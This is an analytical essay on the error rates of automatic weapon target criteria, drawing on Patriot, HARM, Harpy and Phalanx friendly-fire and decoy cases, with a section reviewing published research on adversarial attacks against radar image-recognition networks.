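In principle, ZG710 had several protections. The relevant IFF modes were Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Voice and data links to battalion headquarters should have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew could also decide not to fire.

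The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which is what the board meant by operating "autonomously". Without the equipment, the crew lacked the wider air picture, and the board believed its absence might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. A shared cause like this can make it much more likely that a battery lacks both. To use invented numbers, if one battery in ten lacks the codes and one in ten lacks the air picture, one in a hundred lacks both when the faults are unrelated, but one in ten does when both faults come from the same missing equipment.

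Something similar may have happened on the aircraft. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. Such a failure could also have disabled Mode 1, in which case loading the codes would not have saved the aircraft. The board still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

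IFF was also less separate from the flight criteria than it appeared, because the lack of a reply was itself one of the characteristics by which Patriot identified a hostile missile. So when the crew saw the missile symbol and then noted that the track had not replied, the silence was not new evidence. Silence is weaker evidence the more often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Since a missile never replies, silence multiplies the odds that the track is a missile by 1/r, where r is the probability that a friendly aircraft fails to reply. This factor is 50 when r is 2% but only 5 when r is 20%. For a battery with no Mode 1 codes, silence on Mode 1 was not evidence of a missile, because no aircraft would have replied. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many training exercises.

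The crew's judgement might have been the most independent check, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats more than Iraqi ones and did not focus on recognising false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had declined. In the first formula, a crew that accepts whatever the display shows leaves e close to 1. A crew that reliably stopped nine false fits in ten would lower e to 0.1, and broad criteria would then do no more harm than tight ones.

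Hawley found that the Army could have known this. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and the information did not reach operator training or battle procedures. So crews were supervising the system without knowing how often or in what circumstances it was wrong.

After the Tornado's loss, units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. The F/A-18 was lost on 2 April, while this rule was in force. The system reported a ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries below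 were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor searched for the reported missile with its own seeker and found the jet.

The second look failed because the order that began it also released the weapon. The case shows that N in the base-rate arithmetic has to include everything the sensors report, even reports that may have no object behind them. A reviewer who counts only the aircraft in the area will leave out phantom tracks.

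The RAF's remedies were meant to reveal hidden IFF failures. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Procedures already existed for flying with a failed transponder, but the crew of ZG710 could not have used them without knowing about the fault. The board also found the instructions to aircrew misleading. With a working warning, a crew can arrange other protection before they need the IFF.

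Approval by a person also has an error rate, so none of this makes automatic criteria uniquely dangerous. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. If that is right, the incident is no evidence about automatic profiles, but it is an example of an error in human approval.

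### When an opponent chooses the input

The Tornado fitted the Patriots' target profile by accident in 2003, without anyone trying to deceive the system. The formulas can predict accidents of this kind. A measured error rate is an average over some population, such as the aircraft that flew past during a trial. It is a fair guide to the next aircraft if that aircraft comes from a similar population and nobody has chosen it for its effect on the system.

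An opponent who can spoof signals can choose what fits the criteria. In the invented example, 0.05% of aircraft fit the tight criteria, so a reviewer would expect 0.0025 false fits from five additional aircraft, which almost certainly means none. But if the opponent can produce five signals that always fit, the battery gets five false fits, and the share of fits that are real falls from 82% to 43%. This happens even though the engineers measured the 0.05% correctly and it still holds for ordinary aircraft. An opponent can also alter a real target so that it falls outside the profile, which makes the 90% detection rate unreliable too.

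Deliberate false fits are also more likely to recur than accidental ones. The ZG710 case required a dead transponder, a particular descent and a battery without its equipment, and that combination might not recur for years. A deception that works once will probably work again until the defenders notice it and change something. The number of false fits then depends on what each one requires and how many the opponent can produce. Estimating that number takes information about the opponent's equipment and knowledge, which counts of ordinary traffic don't provide.

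Tightening the criteria helps against deception only to the extent that it makes the required signal harder for an opponent to produce. Narrowing a permitted speed range from 500 knots wide to 50 might cut accidental fits by a factor of ten while barely hindering an opponent who can control speed precisely. Requiring a feature that only the real target can physically produce would help much more, if such a feature exists.

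### Research on deceiving target recognition

Much of the research on this problem concerns automatic target recognition, in which software labels objects in sensor images. A good deal of it uses synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite into a picture of the ground and works at night and through cloud. Researchers typically train a neural network on labelled images of military vehicles, then measure its accuracy on new images before and after altering them to mislead it.

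Accuracy on unaltered images can be very different from accuracy under attack. In the tests in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), an undefended network labelled 90% of unaltered images correctly. Under the strongest of the standard attacks, which change the image only slightly, its accuracy was between 0% and 0.2%. The paper also tested randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer. With a little noise, accuracy on unaltered images rose to over 99%, but accuracy under the same attacks stayed below 1%. The paper's own defence uses a generative model to produce views of the object from other angles. At its best setting, its accuracy was about 94% with or without the attacks.

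A reviewer who compared these systems only on ordinary images would have chosen the one that scored 99%, which failed almost completely under attack. The ordinary error rate understated the danger and also ranked the systems in the wrong order.

Other results are less extreme. In their review, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, Arun, Soni and Bazil Raj (2026) report that a basic network's accuracy fell from 93.4% on ordinary images to 52.1% under attack. The best defended model they compared fell from 95.2% to 78.0%, but it needed about five times as much computation per image. They judged models of its kind unsuitable for small onboard computers unless engineers first compress them. Adversarial training, in which developers include misleading examples in the training data, also often requires a larger network, according to *ARMOR* (2026). The extra computation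 matters for a small drone or missile, which has limited power and little time to decide.

In all these tests the attacker alters the digital image. An enemy in the field would normally have to change the scene, and the effect would have to survive distance, weather, viewing angle and the sensor's processing. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated changes of this kind for radar images. Their method misled one widely used network 69.1% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the network but did not know the radar's viewing angle. They also point out that such attacks on radar recognition have been tested only in simulation, never physically.

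In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tried a physical version for cameras looking down from the air. In simulation, their patterns had a net success rate of 12.1% after they subtracted the effect of placing any object of the same size on the vehicle, which accounted for much of the apparent success against object detectors. The patterns also worked unevenly across models. When the researchers printed and photographed the patterns, they detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. It showed only that the true rate was probably no higher than 13.3%, which is consistent with the simulated rate. The earlier physical tests they cite disagree with one another. One team reported success against an overhead detector, while others found that much of the effect disappears outside simulation.

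DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, a programme page from the US military's research agency, reports that researchers have tested these attacks in simulation or under well-controlled physical conditions, but nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. The risk to fielded systems therefore remains largely unknown. The programme aims to build a team that can assess this risk by attacking military AI systems in realistic conditions.

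Putting any of these percentages into the formula as f would be a mistake, because the digital results assume more access than most opponents will have, and even a firm physical result would cover only the deceptions the researchers tried. Using the rate from ordinary testing as if it also covered deception would be a worse mistake. A reviewer can report the expected number of accidental errors, with the traffic it assumes, and alongside it describe what a capable team achieved when it tried to fool the system, how much that team knew, and what the attempt cost.

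## Testing the class against an opponent who controls the signal: anti-radiation weapons

Anti-radiation weapons have been used in combat for decades, often against opponents who were trying to defeat them. Air forces have fired about 4,000 HARM missiles in combat, according to the manufacturer's figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Upgraded HARM Hits Target in Test Shot*. Radar operators control the signal that defines the target class, which makes the class less sharp than it seems. An object either transmits a radar signal or does not, but operators can stop transmitting or set up another transmitter that imitates the radar. The signal also does not identify its owner, as the example of the captured radar showed.

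When a weapon misses the intended radar, the harm it does depends on where it lands. It may hit a decoy or an empty field, which only wastes the weapon. It may come down many miles away, on whatever is there. Or it may hit a real transmitter that its users never wanted to attack, perhaps one of their own.

### How the weapon finds a radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. The pulse weakens on the way out and the echo weakens again on the way back, so an aircraft can often detect a radar from further away than the radar can detect the aircraft. An anti-radiation weapon carries a receiver, called a seeker, that compares incoming signals with a target profile, the stored characteristics (such as frequency) of the radars it is supposed to attack. The weapon then steers towards the source of any signal that matches.

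The HARM's seeker covers only a limited field ahead of the missile, as the RAF officer D. R. Andrew explains in *Suppression of Enemy Air Defences*, so some aircraft carry separate equipment that detects radars over a wider field and estimates their position. The crew passes the position to the missile, points the missile in roughly the right direction and fires. Before German Tornados fly, a military centre in Trier prepares data on the radars their crews may meet. So people choose the types of radar in advance, and the crew chooses one signal just before launch.

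Crews can also fire a HARM at a suspected radar site, hoping the radar will start transmitting while the missile is in the air. Andrew considers this pre-emptive shot the least desirable use of the missile because nobody has confirmed that a radar is there.

A HARM flies for a few minutes at most. The Harpy drone can search for up to nine hours (Nautiyal, 2025, *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan*), and operators can launch it before detecting a signal. If new transmitters come on at a steady rate in an area, a nine-hour search will meet 540 times as many of them as a one-minute flight. IAI also advertises the wide range of frequencies the Harpy's seeker covers, which lets the drone attack more kinds of radar but also means that more kinds of unintended transmitter could fit the target class.

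*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reports that many people regard the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, but that it is unclear whether any army has used it in autonomous mode. The Harop, a newer variant, has a camera through which an operator can select a target or call off the attack. Most of the public evidence on how well the target class works in practice therefore comes from missiles that aircrew launched.

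Still, some of those missiles were closer to a Harpy than to a missile fired at a known radar. British crews fired about 120 ALARM missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Andrew reports that they launched most of them in a corridor-clearing mode because they lacked timely intelligence on where the enemy's air-defence batteries were. In that mode, the missiles spread out along a corridor through the defences and look for threat radars. People chose the corridor and the types of radar, and sensor data determined which radar, if any, a missile would strike.

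### Radars that go silent

In 1991 the American-led coalition exploited air-defence crews' need for radar. It sent drones that imitated strike aircraft towards Iraq, and the Iraqis switched on their radars to meet the apparent attack. Coalition aircraft fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24 hours, according to RAND analyst Benjamin Lambeth's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002). By the sixth day, Iraqi radar emissions had fallen by 95%. Surviving Iraqi units had learned to switch off their radars whenever they suspected a HARM attack.

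Yugoslav crews already knew this when NATO began bombing in March 1999. Lambeth traces their methods to the no-fly zones over Iraq, where Iraqi crews had practised them for years after the Gulf War. The Yugoslavs dispersed their missile batteries and kept most radars off. An American commander said the crews would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down.

NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs in the 78-day campaign. Well over half were pre-emptive shots, perhaps partly because reacting took too long. By one account that Lambeth cites, a Yugoslav missile reached its target before a crew could detect the launch and fire a HARM. In the final week, NATO could confirm that it had destroyed only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 missile batteries. Will McLaughlin of the US Air Force's Materiel Command writes in *Hostile Airspace* that the Yugoslavs fired as many missiles on the last day as on the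 first.

The ratio of about 250 HARMs for each SA-6 battery (743 divided by three) exaggerates the failure. Crews also fired HARMs at other radars, and NATO may have destroyed batteries without being able to confirm it. Political restrictions also kept aircraft away from some early-warning radars and from the best directions of attack.

A radar that is off can't guide a missile. The Yugoslavs reportedly fired more than 800 surface-to-air missiles and shot down only two aircraft. Lambeth's book *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001) concludes that the pressure on Yugoslav crews to hide and move made them much less effective. Jamming, towed decoys and evasive flying also protected NATO aircraft, so it is hard to say how much HARM anti-radiation missiles contributed. A HARM that hit nothing may still have kept a radar off for the few minutes that mattered. But this protection lasts only while the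 attacker keeps up the threat, and NATO was still having to do so when the war ended.

The HARM had the same target class in both wars and worked well in 1991. A reviewer who relied on that record in 1999 would have overestimated how many radars the missile would destroy, because the opponent had changed its behaviour.

Decoys also waste weapons. Suppose an opponent sets up three decoy transmitters for every real radar and the weapon can't tell them apart. Only one in four transmitters that match the target class is then a real radar, so an attacker will on average use three weapons on decoys for each one that goes to a radar. The effect on bystanders depends on where the decoys are.

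### Missiles that come down elsewhere

According to Andrew, a HARM that loses its signal changes to a shallower flight path and searches for other suitable emissions. If it finds none, it eventually glides into the ground, possibly a long way from the intended target. The longer flight gives the missile another chance to hit a radar, but it also carries a live warhead over places that nobody assessed before launch.

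In late April 1999 a HARM destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, the Bulgarian capital, about 40 miles from the Yugoslav border. Nobody was hurt. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* reports NATO's explanation that the pilot fired in self-defence after a Yugoslav radar locked on to a NATO jet, and that the missile strayed into Bulgaria when the radar switched off. No one has shown that the pilot was wrong to target the radar, but the missile hit a house that nobody had chosen.

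By early June, six missiles had fallen in Bulgaria. A British minister told the House of Lords that NATO had admitted five came from its aircraft in error (Hansard, 1999). The sixth was probably Yugoslav, and none injured anyone. The minister did not say what types of missile they were. If all five of NATO's were HARMs, they made up only 0.7% of the 743.

That is a poor estimate of how often HARMs strayed, because it leaves out every missile that landed inside Yugoslavia. Andrew writes that most pre-emptive shots received no signal from their intended targets and landed beyond them. If that happened with more than half of the at least 372 pre-emptive shots, roughly 190 or more HARMs overshot their targets. Most of these probably hit fields or woods, but nothing in the missile's design ensured this, and the result would have been worse over a city.

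Britain's ALARM missile responds differently when a radar is not transmitting. Before launch, the crew can load the coordinates of a known or suspected radar. The missile flies there and searches for the expected signal, in some modes while hanging from a parachute. If it detects nothing, it falls on the coordinates, which in Moyes's terms changes the attack from one on a "what" to one on a "where".

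Andrew argues that this removes the HARM's problem of collateral damage in pre-emptive shots. That holds only if the coordinates are right and a strike there would be acceptable even without a radar. In one of Andrew's imagined missions, a crew sends two ALARMs to a point midway between three sites that a battery is known to move among. If the radar stayed silent, both missiles would hit that point, which was chosen only because it is equally far from all three sites. But someone could at least check a map beforehand to see what was there.

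### The wrong transmitter

During the 1991 war, an American F-4G crew fired a HARM that hit the tail of an American B-52 bomber. According to The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel's Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart A B-52's Tail*, the crew probably fired at a real threat and the missile locked on to one of the bomber's own radars on the way. That radar may have been the one that aimed the tail guns or the one that warned of incoming missiles. Others believe that the crew mistook the bomber's signal for an enemy's from the start.

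The bomber landed near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia and was out of action for the rest of the war. Inspectors there could conclude only that ground fire was highly unlikely to have caused the damage, according to We Are The Mighty's *Why the B-52 Bomber no longer activates its tail guns*. On either account, the B-52 fitted the target profile because of its own defensive equipment.

On 24 March 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, an American F-16 fired a HARM at another Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. The battery's radar had locked on to the jet. The missile damaged the radar, and the military reported no casualties. A spokesman quoted by Fox News said everyone involved had acted according to their training.

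The pilot in 2003 chose the target, and the missile hit it. A more accurate seeker wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was about whose radar it was. In 1991, if the War Zone's version is right, the crew chose properly and the missile homed in on something else. So having a person choose the target doesn't prevent either error, although it does give someone a chance to notice that a signal is from a friendly unit. With a Harpy in its autonomous mode, nobody gets that chance after launch, so its users have to keep friendly radars out of its profile or search area.

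The record contains no sign that an enemy arranged either accident. In each case, the aircraft hit something on its own side that was transmitting normally. The first formula in the previous section applies to such cases reasonably well, provided N includes friendly transmitters. The B-52 case suggests that a reviewer could easily leave some out, since few people would list a bomber among the radars in an area.

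### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 8 and 9 May, India attacked Pakistani air-defence sites with drones, reportedly including the Harpy and the Harop. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds overwhelming evidence for the attack on the morning of 8 May, including debris from Harpy-type drones at several places in Pakistan. There was also debris from Banshee target drones, which India probably sent as decoys.

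The two governments gave very different accounts of the results. In *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), the Press Information Bureau wrote that India's loitering munitions had each found and destroyed valuable targets, including radars and missile systems. It also announced that India had neutralised an air-defence system at Lahore. But in its briefing on 9 May, India had claimed only one radar from attacks on four sites that night, which is hard to reconcile with every drone succeeding.

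Pakistan claimed to have stopped nearly all the drones. According to Quwa's *2025 Indian-Pakistani Conflict* (2025), it announced 25 shot down on 8 May and 48 more by midday on 9 May. It admitted that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment. The Stimson Center takes this admission as partial support for India's claim about Lahore.

Two later assessments disagree about the other radars. A Swiss report quoted in India TV's *India's air superiority coerced Pakistan into a ceasefire during Operation Sindoor* (2026) counts twelve sites struck over the two days and describes the loss of at least two early-warning radars, at Chunian and Pasrur, as visually documented. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, by the Pakistan-trained analyst Usman Haider, finds no commercial imagery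 to confirm either loss. Both could be right if the Swiss report relies on photographs or video from another source.

Haider thinks the drones neutralised very few systems for the number launched. Shaheer Ahmad (2026), of a Pakistani air-power institute, counts 78 attack drones in the first two days. If we credit India with the radars at Lahore, Chunian and Pasrur, that is one radar for every 26 drones. The ratio is rough, because the drone count comes from one side and includes drones that don't home on radar.

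Pakistani accounts attribute the drones' failure to radar silence and decoys. An unnamed defence source told The News, in *How Pakistan thwarted India's attempt to destroy its air defences* (2025), that Pakistan had switched its radars off while the drones were flying. Ahmad adds that it set up decoy radars, waited for the drones to run down, and then shot at them with anti-aircraft guns. If this is true, the drones still kept Pakistan's radars off for as long as they flew, which India might reasonably count as a success even if they destroyed nothing.

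In Indian accounts, India deceived Pakistan. According to The Week's *Inside India's SEAD mission* (2025), India sent pilotless aircraft disguised as fighters, Pakistan turned on its radars to engage them, and India then launched loitering munitions. The coalition used a similar method in 1991. The Indian and Pakistani accounts conflict only if they describe the same hours, since the radars could have been off one night and on another.

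Pakistan says it used a similar tactic against India. The source in The News claimed that Pakistani drones drew fire from an Indian S-400 air-defence battery, which revealed its position, and that a Pakistani jet then destroyed one of its radars. The Stimson Center considers Pakistan's claims of hits on Indian radars plausible but largely unsupported.

These claims don't show how well the Harpy recognises radars, because the public accounts combine its results with those of the Harop, whose operator may have picked out targets by camera. Haider also points out that it's hard to tell how many drones Pakistan shot down or jammed and how many failed or ran out of fuel.

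Pakistani officials claimed that a civilian died in the attack on 8 May. A drone could have killed someone by striking near a radar, by missing, or by falling after gunfire hit it, and the claim doesn't establish which. Any of these could have happened in Lahore or Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, which the attacks reached. Bode and Watts recommend that states not use loitering munitions autonomously in populated areas.

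On 21 November 2026 an Iranian drone destroyed the radar of an American Patriot battery in Bahrain, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Destroys Patriot Radar in Bahrain, U.S. Officials Acknowledge Loss* (2026). A drone can reach a radar by flying to its coordinates instead of homing on its signal, so the loss alone is not evidence that a radar-homing weapon worked.

### What the repairs would have changed

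Raytheon has upgraded the HARM to deal with some of these problems. In a test in Utah, an F-16 fired an upgraded missile that ignored a decoy transmitter and hit the intended radar, the company told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The upgrade also improves the missile's navigation and limits where it can fly. Other designers have added a second kind of sensor. India's Rudram-II has an infrared seeker that forms an image of the target, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

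The table gives a rough judgement of whether each kind of repair would have prevented the cases above. "Return to position" means a missile that loses its signal continues to the radar's last known location, as the ALARM can.

| Repair | What it changes | House near Sofia | B-52 | Patriot radar | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy rejection | Narrows the recognised class | No | No | No | Those it can recognise |
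| Infrared image | Narrows the recognised class | No | Probably | Probably not | Those that don't look like a radar |
| Return to position | Replaces further search with a fixed place | Probably | Possibly | No | No |
| Forbidden zones | Adds an enforced limit | Yes | No | Only if the battery was in a zone | Only if the decoy was in a zone |

A narrower target class would have done little to protect the house near Sofia. The missile had lost its target and was going to land somewhere, and stricter recognition would only have made it less likely to find another radar. A forbidden zone over Bulgaria would have kept it out even after the seeker had lost the signal. But the zone depends on the missile's navigation, so an opponent who can disrupt that navigation might weaken the limit without imitating a radar.

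Flying to the last known position protects less against deception, because a missile that calculated that position from a decoy's signal will fly accurately to the decoy. Coordinates that people checked against other intelligence before launch don't have this weakness, but they can be out of date.

The technical repairs would have done little to protect the Patriot battery, because it was a real radar and would have looked like one to an infrared seeker. Up-to-date information on friendly positions would have helped more, whether given to the pilot or programmed into the missile as a forbidden zone. After the incident, US Central Command looked for changes to its procedures.

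Raytheon's announcement is also limited evidence that the upgraded missile can reject decoys. One success in one trial rules out only success rates below 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten successes in ten trials would rule out rates below 74%. The Utah launch was part of a longer series, so the Air Force presumably knows more. But an opponent can build a different decoy after the missile enters service.

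Longer ranges are loosening one existing limit, the area a missile can reach. Haider gives India's older Kh-31P anti-radiation missile a range of 110 km, the Rudram-II 300 km and the American AARGM-ER more than 200 km. Japan will begin procuring the AARGM-ER in 2027, according to Militarnyi's *Japan to Arm Fighter Jets with AARGM-ER Missiles* (2026). Longer range protects aircrews by letting them fire from further away. But a missile that can fly three times as far can in principle come down anywhere in an area nine times as large, unless something else confines it.

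### Who pays for a deception

In publicly documented cases, opponents who switched off their radars or used decoys mostly made the attacker waste munitions and time. The worst confirmed damage to bystanders in these cases is one wrecked house. Pakistan also claims that a civilian was killed in 2025, but nobody has explained the death. Sceptics of narrow classes are right that opponents exploited the signal, but those in Yugoslavia did so mainly to save their radars and had little to gain from sending a missile into a Bulgarian suburb.

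Civilians may also have suffered indirectly. NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet for most of the 1999 campaign, and Lambeth writes that this contributed to at least one attack in which a crew mistook civilian traffic for military vehicles. Little of this can fairly be attributed to the HARM, because the height limit was mainly a response to guns and shoulder-fired missiles, many of which don't need a radar.

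Bystanders are in more danger when a weapon keeps searching after losing its target, especially over a city. The danger also grows if civilian transmitters fit the target profile or an opponent places a decoy near homes. The attacker still loses a munition to the decoy, but the warhead explodes among civilians. The opponent might have placed the decoy there carelessly, or so that the attacker would be blamed. A crew that sees where the signal is coming from can decide not to fire, but a Harpy can't make that decision because its seeker can't detect homes.

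A reviewer can't know in advance where an enemy will put its decoys, but the weapon's response to losing the signal is part of its design, and engineers can test it on a range. If the weapon flies on in search of another signal, the reviewer can map the whole area it might reach and find out who lives there.

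## Testing a class defined by speed and direction: close-in weapon systems

The target class of a close-in weapon system is roughly "a fast object closing on this ship". These systems depend on an attacking missile having to keep flying towards the ship to carry out its attack. A radar crew, by contrast, can switch off the signal that an anti-radiation missile follows. Because the class is defined by how an object moves, regardless of what it is or who sent it, a friendly aircraft on the wrong course can also belong to it.

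### From detection to firing

Navies started looking for a last defence against missiles after October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with three Soviet-designed missiles. The United States developed the Phalanx. According to the reference site NavWeaps, its search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an incoming object about 10 nautical miles away. Software tracks the object and checks the track against three criteria:

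- The object must be getting closer. The software discards anything moving away from the ship.
- Its heading and speed must allow it to manoeuvre and hit the ship.
- Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust.

The software ranks the objects that meet its criteria by urgency. A second radar locks on to the target at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two miles. This radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring the rounds onto the target. The gun stops firing when the target disappears from the radar, or when it abruptly changes speed and direction because its airframe is breaking up. The gun then moves to the next target, and the software can handle up to six at a time.

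A missile flying at 600 knots covers 10 nautical miles in a minute. Impact would come 60 seconds after detection, 30 seconds after the lock and 12 seconds after the first round. A missile twice as fast would halve these times. Such short times are the main reason for letting the gun fire without an order.

Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so its software cannot distinguish a friendly jet from an enemy missile on the same course at the same speed. An IFF check would not always prevent this mistake, because it can fail, as it did in Kuwait in 2003.

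### What the crew can stop

The crew controls the gun mainly by choosing its mode. In automatic mode, the gun goes through the whole sequence by itself. In manual mode, someone has to order it to fire. In standby, it doesn't fire, although its radar can still search. The crew can also change the speed limits, which widens or narrows the target class before anything appears on the radar.

A crew that leaves the gun in automatic mode has to intervene before the target comes within about two miles. For the 600-knot missile, that allows 48 seconds from detection. A friendly jet approaching at 340 knots would take about 85 seconds to cover the same distance. That is plenty of time for a sailor who already knows the jet is friendly, but it may be too little for one who still has to find out. Stopping the gun after it opens fire may be too late, since it fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, depending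 on the model.

Mechanical and software stops also keep the gun from shooting into its own ship. They work regardless of what the radar has detected, but they leave directions the gun can't cover.

### Just inside the class and just outside it

Jets returning to an aircraft carrier fly fast towards a group of ships, so at least some will meet the targeting criteria of a gun on one of those ships. A video published with The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* shows a Phalanx on the USS Germantown pointing itself at a Harrier jet during a test.

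Some real threats may fall outside the class. A missile that passes one ship on its way to another might fail the direction criterion, and a slow attack drone might be below the minimum speed. An operator can lower the minimum, but helicopters and light aircraft also fly slowly, so the class would then include more of them.

A target in this class is harder to fake than a radar. A small transmitter can produce a radar's signal, but the surest way to imitate a fast object closing on a ship is to launch one. An opponent might try to create false tracks by jamming. According to NavWeaps, the Phalanx still distinguished small missile-like targets from nearby islands under heavy jamming in trials aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977.

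An opponent can still make the gun waste ammunition, for example by sending a cheap drone. A full magazine lasts about 20 seconds of continuous fire, and crews of the first model needed 10 to 30 minutes to reload. But the drone would hardly count as a false positive, because a crew would want to shoot down anything an enemy flies at the ship. Most of the false positives to worry about with this class therefore come from the ship's own side.

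### A gun in standby: USS Stark

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. An analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute reconstructs the attack. An American radar aircraft had reported the jet an hour earlier. At 9:02 p.m. the jet's radar locked on to the Stark for several seconds. A minute later an operator asked to warn the pilot by radio, but Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who was directing the ship's response, said to wait. The jet turned towards the ship at 9:05 and fired its first missile at 9:07, from 22.5 nautical miles away. The crew put the Phalanx in standby at about 9:08. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second less than a minute later.

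Phalanx was built to shoot down missiles like the two fired at the Stark, but nobody had put it in a mode in which it could fire. That may not fully explain the failure, although NavWeaps concludes that Phalanx failed because it wasn't turned on. The first missile struck near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and there is no sign that the gun's radar, which was searching in standby, detected either missile. The U.S. Naval Institute analysis suggests that automatic mode might have stopped both, but only if the Stark had also turned broadside to the attack.

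The crew had reasons to be relaxed. Iraq was nearly an ally, and its aircraft flew over American warships every day and had flown about 330 missions of this type in nine months. Commanders were anxious not to shoot one down by mistake, and a gun in automatic mode would have endangered any that came close on the wrong heading.

False alarms may also have contributed to the missed attack. The sailor at the console that should have warned of incoming missiles had turned off its audible alarm, and later explained that it went off too easily and was distracting. Nobody knows whether the alarm would have sounded that night. But a criterion wide enough to catch every missile can still lead to misses if it produces so many alarms that people stop listening. The formulas for expected errors omit this effect because they count false positives and false negatives separately.

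Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer Coontz had dealt with an Iraqi Mirage without handing the decision to a machine. They asked the pilot for identification when the jet was 39 miles away, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned towards the ship. This worked because the crew started while the aircraft was still far outside the gun's range.

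### Chaff and a battleship: USS Jarrett

On 25 February 1991, American and British warships were shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait when an Iraqi shore battery fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away. The frigate Jarrett was two to three miles from the Missouri, with its Phalanx gun in what the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H* calls "automatic engagement" mode. The gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. Most bounced off, but one went through the upper metal of a bulkhead and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. A missile from the British destroyer Gloucester destroyed the Silkworm.

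No person ordered the burst. The U.S. Department of Defense blames an "anomaly" in the gun but does not explain it. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a speed criterion working as designed should have excluded the cloud. The incident looks more like the result of a fault in sensing or software than of an overly broad target class, and narrower speed limits might not have helped.

A friendly ship launched the chaff to deceive an enemy missile, and another friendly ship's gun responded to it. When several ships defend themselves at once, each ship's weapons also have to classify the decoys launched by the others. A test with one ship and one target would not cover this situation.

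The burst also hit the Missouri, a battleship in the line of fire that was outside the target class because it was neither fast nor airborne. NavWeaps gives one common type of Phalanx round an effective range of about 1,600 yards, but the round can fly 6,000, so even with perfect classification a crew has to know what lies beyond the target.

### An aircraft towing a target: the Yugiri

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising against a target towed by an American A-6 Intruder, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The War Zone reports that the jet was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots in clear weather when the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived.

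Investigators concluded that human error was the cause, though early reports had blamed a mechanical failure. According to NavWeaps, a review board found that the Phalanx was under manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 had left the gun's engagement zone. The radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target behind it.

A gun that selects targets by motion can barely distinguish a jet from the target it is towing, because both approach at the same speed and on the same course. The jet comes first, so only the timing of the officer's order could protect it. How hard that timing was depends on the length of the tow cable, on which the two governments disagreed. American officials put it at around 2.5 miles, which would leave roughly 25 seconds between the jet and the target. A Japanese official put it at 100 metres, which would leave about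 half a second. The board's finding makes more sense with the longer cable, since nobody could have timed an order to fit half a second.

Other kinds of gun have made this mistake too. The NavWeaps page includes an account from a man who served on the destroyer Halsey Powell in 1967, when the ship's radar-guided gun locked on to a target's tow cable and began following it towards the aircraft. A shell burst halfway along the cable. The operators had been told that the radar tended to follow the cable.

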